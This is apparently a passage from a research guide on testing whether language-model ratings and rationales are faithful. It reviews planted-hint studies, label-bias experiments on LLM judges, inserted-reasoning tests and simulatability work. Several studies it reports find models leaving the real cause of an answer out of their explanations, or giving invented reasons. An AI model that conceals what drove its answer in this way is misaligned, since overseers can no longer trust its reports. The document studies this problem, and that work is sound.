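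The table shows the results with 500 human labels. Each gain is the percentage of extra human labels it would take to reach the same precision without the model. The simpler method chose items at random and used the model's labels in full.

| Quantity | Random choice | Choice by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of left-leaning articles | 21% | 30% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 61% | 64% |
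| Agreement about global warming and words such as "expert" | 14% | 103% |
| Politeness and hedging | −17% | 30% |
| Politeness and "we" | −8% | 319% |

The two shares are averages, so they are the closest match to a mean rating, and choosing texts by confidence added little there. The larger gains in the other rows can't all be due to confidence, because the method that used it also tuned λ. The simpler method fixed λ at 1, which is why it could do worse than using no model. For politeness, the selection probabilities also depended on whether a text contained the words under study.

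In another test on global warming, the researchers added random noise to the confidence values. The gain shrank but stayed positive, and the confidence intervals remained valid, which they credit to tuning λ. Tuning λ on a random sample is therefore a sensible first step when estimating a mean rating. Choosing items by confidence is worth adding if a pilot sample shows clearly larger errors at low confidence.

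For this purpose, confidence needs to predict how far a human label will be from the model's rating, so the natural question is the one about a panel of readers. Asking it in a separate call after the rating is safer. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence changed how many tweets they labelled as offensive language or hate speech, upwards for some models and downwards for others. If the confidence question has to be in the rating prompt, it should be included for all 1,000 situations, because a correction estimated under one prompt may not fit ratings collected under another.

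## Testing whether the rationale names what changed the rating

Human labels can correct a model's average rating, but they can't show whether its rationales are true. GPT-3.5 explained its 7 for the long-COVID post by saying that the narrator never explicitly makes circumstances completely responsible. Readers can judge whether that is a good reason for a 7, but finding out whether it produced the rating takes an experiment.

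### Planting a cause

In the usual experiment, researchers add a detail to the prompt that should not affect the rating, see whether the rating changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions the detail. For example, they could add either "The account that posted this is verified" or "The account that posted this is not verified" below the long-COVID post and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Neither line bears on what the narrator thought had caused the situation.

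Ratings vary between runs, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. Suppose the model rates each version 20 times at temperature 1 and averages 7.9 with the verified label and 6.9 with the other label. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(0.64/20 + 0.64/20) = 0.25. The difference of 1.0 is four times the standard error, so the label almost certainly caused it. If all 40 rationales discuss the narrator's helpless tone and none mentions the account, they omit something that changed the rating by a point.

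This shows the label's effect on the average rating, not on any one rating. Some of the 8s would have been 8s without the label, so their rationales don't need to mention it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which is mainly about whether explanations predict a model's behaviour, reduces this problem by keeping only strong effects. It samples each question ten times with the planted cue and ten times without, and counts the cue as a cause only if it raises the share of answers matching the cue by at least 50 percentage points.

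Most studies use multiple-choice questions and call the planted text a hint. They usually report a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose rationale names the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for step-by-step reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts towards particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. This shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

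In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, models disclosed 79% of those that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 36% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer before.

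DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the criterion for disclosure may also have differed. A disclosure rate therefore applies to a particular model, set of hints and scoring method, and may not hold when any of these changes.

### What counts as disclosure

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found disclosure in 74% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases without a keyword match raised the figure to 83%. The figure was 70% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer or just mentioned in passing.

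The gap was largest for the professor hints, at 97% for the keyword search with the panel and 54% for Claude. Rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

The same ambiguity would arise in the Reddit example. A rationale could begin "The account is verified" and then justify an 8 entirely by the narrator's tone. It would mention the label without attributing the higher rating to it, and a reader would probably conclude that the label hadn't raised the rating. It is safer to count mentions and attributions separately and report both.

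A model can also get a high disclosure rate by mentioning the label all the time. Suppose a researcher plants it in 100 posts:

| | Rationale mentions the label | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed the rating | 30 | 10 |
| Label made no difference | 45 | 15 |

The disclosure rate is 30/40, or 75%, but the model also mentions the label in 75% of the cases where it made no difference. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore use the correlation between influence and mention. With a and b for the cells in the top row and c and d for those in the bottom row, it is

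φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here ad and bc are both 450, so φ is 0. The mentions contain no information about when the label mattered.

Cheah and colleagues found φ values near zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B before training. Fine-tuning taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, with a correlation of up to 0.66, but they still struggled to mention those insertions in their explanations. A model can therefore have the information a faithful rationale needs and still leave it out. Reinforcement learning that rewarded mentions only when the insertion had changed the answer raised φ to as much as 0.66.

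Telling the model to report any hints takes less work than training, but it can lead the model to report hints that aren't there. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without instructions about hints, the models mentioned them in 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't measure how often models hide an influence. When told to look for hints and report them, the models did so in 100% of trials that contained one, but they also reported a hint in 68% of trials that contained none.

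The last two figures are probably too high, because the scoring relied on keywords such as "hint" and "notice". "I notice no hints" would have counted as a report. The effects on the answers are easier to interpret. The instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow the wrong hints 23.7 points more often. Asking a model to list everything that might influence its rating could therefore change the rating.

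Mehta also asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was leading and came in the same conversation as the hint, so the models may have found the hint only when asked about it.

### Labels on the texts being judged

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the Reddit example. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. A line after the texts described each one as recent (2025) or old (1950), or its author as educated or uneducated, and the researchers swapped the labels. The table covers 100 pairs of short stories. "Shift" is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the first story before and after the swap. "Mentioned" is the percentage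 of reasons that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

If judges mentioned a label exactly when it decided the verdict, the two figures for each label would be roughly equal. For Claude 3 Haiku and dates, they were 71 and 0. These models are old now, but the result shows that a set of sensible-looking reasons can reveal very little about a strong bias.

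Reasons also named a factor that had little effect on the verdict. When Qwen3 judged answers to factual questions, 46% of its reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. A reader who looked only at the reasons would have worried about ethnic bias and missed Qwen3's much larger bias towards educated authors when it judged short stories.

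Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn the idea into a general requirement called cue invariance. Let X be the texts, C an irrelevant cue such as a label, r the verdict, e the explanation, and f(e) any measurable property of the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[f(e) | X, C] = E[f(e) | X]

A judge shows outcome anchoring if the cue changes its verdicts, and rationale anchoring if the cue changes its explanations. Both can occur together, but an explanation can also shift towards a label while the verdict stays the same.

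Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair, so they were similar in quality. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Each pair had labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers then swapped these labels or replaced them with meaningless badges. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary when it gave a brief explanation with its verdict.

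| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The outcome anchoring is large. All five judges preferred the first summary more often with labels than without, even when the labels were swapped so that the second summary was labelled as a language model's work. A simple preference for that label would have moved verdicts to the second summary. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

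The evidence for rationale anchoring is weaker. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues checked whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the source the label favoured or to a description of the other source. It was closer to the description of the favoured source in about 43% of cases for Mistral, 25 to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other models. Even if the labels had no effect on the wording, the figure could easily be around 50%, so these percentages mean little without the same measurement for explanations written without labels.

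### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. It has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no scores yet.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict that refers to the notes.

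With the plain prompt, the "true" labels moved 29 to 51% of verdicts towards the summary that the label favoured. With fixed evidence, they moved at most 1%. Telling the judge only to consider the same four criteria before deciding raised the shift to 55 to 71%. The quotations and the order of the steps seem to matter more than the list of criteria.

Fixing the evidence also made explanations less responsive to padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text, 30 to 55% of explanations echoed that cue under the plain prompt, compared with 15 to 26% with fixed evidence.

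Most of the improvement in verdicts came from ties. Judges with fixed evidence called 82 to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. Judges given the plain prompt never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. A tie was usually the right verdict for these summaries, but the method also needs testing on pairs with a real difference in quality.

For the long-COVID post, a first call could ask the model to quote every sentence that shows what the narrator believed, without giving a rating. A second call would contain only those quotations, the question and the scale. The account label could then affect the rating only through the choice of quotations, which the researcher can check against the post. However, the second call loses context, such as the overall tone, so the ratings need to be compared with human labels again.

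### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

In the planted-label tests on judges, the output format put the verdict before the reason, so the reason could only describe what had caused the verdict. Reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer, which is why the order can change the score.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation names what changed its answer by inserting a reason into the model's reasoning. They chose 50 requests with predictable answers, such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always includes Einstein. For that list, they inserted a decision to leave Einstein out, written as if it were the model's own thought. The "extreme" reason was hatred of humans, and the "plausible" one was that pseudoscience and political propaganda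 had co-opted his name. After the model answered, they asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Still included the item: extreme | Still included the item: plausible | Disclosed the reason: extreme | Disclosed the reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

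Without the inserted reasoning, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the insertion clearly changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models often gave explanations unrelated to the insertion, such as saying they had wanted a range of scientific fields.

The disclosure rates are lower bounds because a reply counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the follow-up question came after every answer or only after those that omitted the item. If it came after every answer, some replies had no omission to explain, and DeepSeek's rate for plausible reasons among the answers that did change could be as high as 35.3/56.4, or 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to 7%, so the main finding still holds.

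Models may be less likely to disclose hatred of humans because their training discourages such statements. If so, results from the extreme condition would generalize poorly to ordinary rationales, but they would also suggest that models are least likely to disclose the real reason for a rating when that reason is unacceptable. A rating that depended on a narrator's ethnicity would be an obvious example.

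Hao and colleagues say that the models conceal the influence, and report that Qwen3-8B's activations during the explanations aligned with directions associated with sycophancy. The correlations were at most 0.56. The analysis covered only explanations given after an insertion, so it doesn't show that honest explanations would look different, and it is therefore weak evidence of anything like intent.

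Anyone repeating the experiment should also check that the earlier reasoning is still in the conversation when they ask the follow-up question. Chat software often removes it, and a model can't report text it no longer receives. In this study, at least one reply described the note in the model's private reasoning, so the text was evidently available in some runs.

Young's hint experiment found a similar gap without inserting any reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for a choice among four options, so many final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. Either way, a researcher whose interface hides the reasoning sees only the final answer, which is less likely to name the cause.

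### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even a complete reasoning trace doesn't show which of its steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by resampling. They cut a trace off after each step, had the model continue from that point about 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. The importance of step t is the change in that probability:

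importance(t) = Pr(same answer | text up to and including t) − Pr(same answer | text before t)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This step did not change the probability of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote, in similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

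Du and colleagues then had language models read the traces and predict which steps mattered. A step counted as important if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, and only about 2% of steps did. The best model without fine-tuning scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Fine-tuned models did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55 to 60% were important, close to the achievable maximum. On traces that ended in a right answer, only 8 to 16% were.

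These were mathematics problems, the main results come from reasoning by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and none of the readers were people. People might do better, but they would be reading the same text.

A step can also score low and still be necessary. If the model would have worked out an intermediate result in almost any continuation, writing it down adds almost nothing to the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on it.

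The same paper includes a test on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The test used 100 posts where most readers had blamed the poster, and added a suggestion to the prompt that the poster was not in the wrong. The small model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of its responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the prompt had effectively determined the answer before the reasoning began.

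To apply this to the long-COVID post, a researcher could cut the reasoning off after each sentence, sample 50 ratings from each point, and see where the average rating changes. This requires an interface that lets the model continue from partial reasoning, which usually means running an open-weight model. Doing this for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, but it is feasible for a few disputed posts.

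### Omitted causes and invented ones

A rationale that omits a planted cause is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have affected the rating. Suppose the verified label makes the model treat the narrator as a careful reporter, so it takes the sentence about vaccines more literally and gives an 8. A rationale that cites only that sentence correctly identifies one cause of the 8 but omits the label, which changed how the model read the sentence.

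Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of what researchers call unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They took reasoning that had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the text with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The original reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

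They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. If each sample mentions it with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 16 samples, the chance that at least one rationale mentioned the hint reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B when the hint was a professor's opinion. But a 13% chance per rationale is enough to produce that figure, so someone who reads one rationale would still usually miss the hint. For hints hidden in metadata, extra samples barely helped. Resampling can reveal some causes that a single rationale omits, but it requires reading many more rationales.

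Finding invented reasons requires the reverse experiment, removing a reason the model gave and checking whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this for systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the system's stated reasons no longer applied. The decision changed in only 49 to 65% of cases, depending on the system.

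A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of these edits valid. Even if every invalid edit had left the decision unchanged, the best system would have changed its decision in only about 81% of the valid cases (65/80). In the rest, the stated reasons either had not produced the rejection or were only part of what did. The equivalent test for the long-COVID post would be to add a sentence in which the narrator says that circumstances are completely responsible. If the reason GPT-3.5 gave for its 7 did affect the rating, the rating should rise.

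Planted causes are also artificial. A line about account verification is more conspicuous than a post's length or spelling. This may partly explain why Young's results for DeepSeek-R1 differ from Anthropic's, since explicit hints are easier to put into words. A high disclosure rate for conspicuous labels could therefore overstate how often rationales mention subtler influences.

The test detects only causes that someone thought to plant. Training has the same limit. When Cheah and colleagues trained models to disclose one type of insertion, the skill transferred weakly or not at all to another type. The most useful things to plant are those that already vary in the data and should not affect the rating. For the Reddit posts, these include length, spelling mistakes, the name of the forum, and whether the word "helpless" appears in a sentence about something else.

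## Testing whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Another kind of test measures simulatability, which is whether reading a model's rationale helps a person predict how the model will rate an altered version of the text. It should help if the rationale describes what the rating depends on. The researcher doesn't have to guess a cause in advance.

GPT-3.5 gave the long-COVID post a 7, citing a helpless tone but no explicit blame. A reader could infer from this explanation that the rating would rise to 8 or 9 if the narrator blamed bad luck outright, and would fall if the narrator described the same events cheerfully. The statement "The post is about long COVID" is also true, but it supports neither prediction.

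An explanation can pass this test even if the reasons in it are bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that claims to refuse requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a silly policy, but if the claim is accurate, anyone can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

### Predictions before and after reading the rationale

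Suppose a researcher alters one or two sentences in each of 100 Reddit posts. A reader sees each original post, the model's rating of it and the altered version, then predicts the model's new rating. A prediction within one point counts as right. The reader then sees the model's rationale for the original rating and predicts again.

| | Right after reading | Wrong after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right before reading | 65 | 5 |
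| Wrong before reading | 14 | 16 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. A reader who starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points, so it makes sense to divide the gain by that maximum:

normalised gain = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

The gain of 0.09 is a net figure. The rationales corrected 14 predictions but made 5 correct ones wrong, and a researcher who relies on rationales to catch errors should look at both numbers. The sample of 100 posts is also barely large enough to distinguish the gain from zero. The standard error of the difference is √(14 + 5 − 9²/100)/100 = 0.043, so the gain is only about two standard errors from zero.

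The result depends on the reader as well as the rationale. A reader who already knows the model's habits will predict its behaviour accurately without the rationale, and may learn nothing from a completely truthful explanation.

### How much explanations help

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made binary judgements from short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a car should swerve when people will die either way. Each of the 7,000 test pairs contained two similar cases, which usually differed in no more than two features. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer.

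Keeping the cases similar matters because an explanation can't cover everything a model believes. In an example the paper takes from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions of the models' behaviour. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the plain gain in accuracy from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, so the diabetes figure may not apply to rationales for ratings of blame or fairness.

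Some of the shortfall arises because models don't always repeat their own answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling this places on the normalised gain by working out what a reader could achieve by always predicting the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6% against a ceiling of 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B had a gain of 34.9% against a ceiling of 91.0%. Most of the missing information was therefore predictable in principle, but the explanations didn't convey it.

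Some explanations were misleading. In 6 to 9% of cases for the larger models, and 15% for the smallest, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

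The wider pattern doesn't suggest a hidden social bias, although that example does. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about one and a half times as likely if the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used ordinary evidence such as education.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that reasoning a model writes before its answer helps predict its other answers much more than an explanation written afterwards. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning written before the answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written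 after it.

Some of that larger gain may have little to do with self-knowledge. In one printed example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the earlier reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. This nearly reveals the model's answer to the follow-up, which was that the passage doesn't include the date. Naming the most influential sentence, which the researchers found by altering the input, also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. For ratings of short posts, a quotation from the post may therefore be more informative than a fluent reason written after the score.

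### Swapping in another model's explanation

A good summary of a patient's risk factors would help a reader predict almost any competent model's behaviour, so Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the gain was specific to the model. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family. The last column shows the swapped explanation's gain as a share of the original's.

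| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. But another model could supply the information behind roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Hong and Roth found the same pattern, with a larger gap. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

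Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own workings that an outsider lacks. The Gemma result rules out one simpler explanation, that the models were summarising hidden reasoning, because the Gemma models have no hidden reasoning stage.

A model's explanations could also predict its behaviour without the model inspecting anything inside itself. The other model had explained its own answer and knew nothing about the target's other decisions. If one model calls a patient healthy because of normal cholesterol and another because of a normal ECG, each explanation could simply reflect the reasons that model tends to write about. The order of answers and explanations was random, so some explanations came first and could have shaped the answer. A model that habitually writes about cholesterol could then decide accordingly, which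 would make its explanations predictive.

### Training an outsider on the same record

*Would this change your answer?* gave the outsider much more information. It used an AI agent to search model responses for odd behaviour, then edit the prompts and resample to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

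The researchers used experiments like this to create yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. For each of two target models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained the target itself and a copy of the other model on the same 23,944 questions about the target. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target, the target did no better than the other model, though it should have if it could draw on private information as well as the training data.

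Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the conversation and had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better. Tools that translate a model's activations into words or lists of concepts didn't improve Claude's predictions. The activations may still contain the answer, but these tools rarely made the link between a cause and its effect explicit.

### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

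The two tests gave conflicting results on privileged access, but they measured different things. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation gives a reader more information about that model than another model's explanation would. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with thousands of examples of that behaviour. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, just as a new colleague's account of how they work can be informative on their first day but add nothing after a year of working together.

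The tasks also differ. In one test, a model wrote a free-form explanation and a reader made a prediction from it. In the other, the model answered a yes-or-no question about a specific edit. A model could be good at writing down the factors it usually relies on but bad at judging whether changing one of them would change the outcome.

A more decisive experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would train an outsider on the target's past decisions, have it explain a new decision by the target, and compare the gain from its explanation with the gain from the target's own. If the gap of 2 to 4 points disappeared, it would have existed because the outsider knew less about the target's habits.

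Belinda Li and colleagues, however, did find a self-advantage with the same pair of 8-billion-parameter models, in a narrower test about hints. *Would this change your answer?* offers two possible reasons for the difference. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how it behaves in general before any private information can help, which takes more examples when the questions are varied. Training on more data could show which explanation is right.

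### Can a model report what it weighed?

A rating usually depends on several things at once, so a useful self-description should convey how much weight each one carried. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' self-descriptions do this by giving the models preferences with known weights.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each choice was between two options that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100 at random for each attribute, and the character always preferred the option with the higher value of

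score = Σᵢ ωᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights they were using. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the inferred weights.

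| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with the new preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' failure shows that common sense couldn't supply the new weights. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports explained only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). The best published correlation for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

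This is the closest test so far of whether a model can accurately report what it weighed. The last two rows matter most for ratings, because nobody instils the preferences behind an ordinary rating. In those rows, the models chose for 100 new characters using their existing assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports about the instilled preferences also made the models' reports about these existing preferences more accurate.

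But common sense can help predict ordinary preferences. Another model might guess what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal, and the experiment didn't compare the reports with such guesses. The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 therefore shows that training made the reports more accurate, but not that they contain private information. Even for the artificial weights, Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose by a set of weights may also have taught the models to state them.

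The same method works without fine-tuning for ratings of Reddit posts. A researcher could take 20 posts and write eight versions of each, covering every combination of three changes: the narrator blames bad luck outright or doesn't, the tone is helpless or calm, and the post does or doesn't mention people who refused masks. The weight of each change is the average rating with it minus the average without it. If the weights were +1.8, +0.3 and −1.1 points, a self-description that ranked tone first would be wrong. A second model should also estimate the first model's weights, to test whether the first model's self-description is more accurate than an outside estimate.

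### The dispute over privileged access

Tests of privileged access compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions, so the result depends on the choice of outsider. The main positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted their own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same kind and number of facts about the target. The models answered questions about hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, without writing the reply first.

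After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time about its own behaviour, and Llama was correct 36.6% of the time about GPT-4o's. Since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

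This means the models weren't only repeating patterns in the training examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then read off the property in question. That would be a limited kind of privileged access, because a model could predict that it would rate a post 7 without having access to the reasons for that rating. The method should also fail when the reply is too long to work out in advance. As expected, the models did no better than simple guessing when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write.

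Llama also lost its advantage in predicting itself on the question closest to faithfulness, which was whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway its answers. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. This agrees with the negative result in *Would this change your answer?*, where the questions were also about what would change an answer.

#### Does the report follow a change in behaviour?

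If a model has only memorised a description of itself, that description should stop being accurate when the model's behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Although the model had seen no new examples of self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

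Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect with explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether removing part of a prompt would change its answer. One task used Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, with an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. The training labels described the original model's behaviour, but training shifted that behaviour slightly. When the old and new behaviour on these posts called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 82% of the time.

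The test compares the model with its own earlier version, so the result rules out simple copying of the training labels. It doesn't show that the model would do better than an outsider who had watched the new behaviour. The effect also required a penalty that kept behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In the hint task, changes to the activations that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the two depend on some of the same internal processes.

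#### A nearly identical outsider

The difference between GPT-4o and Llama could itself create a self-advantage, because a model might predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and it is most similar to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared 21 open models with other models of varying similarity, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point.

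They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure is the difference in the log probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, Δreport, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English. If a model had privileged access, its Δreport should match its own Δdirect better than that of a nearly identical model, but it didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's reports matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result.

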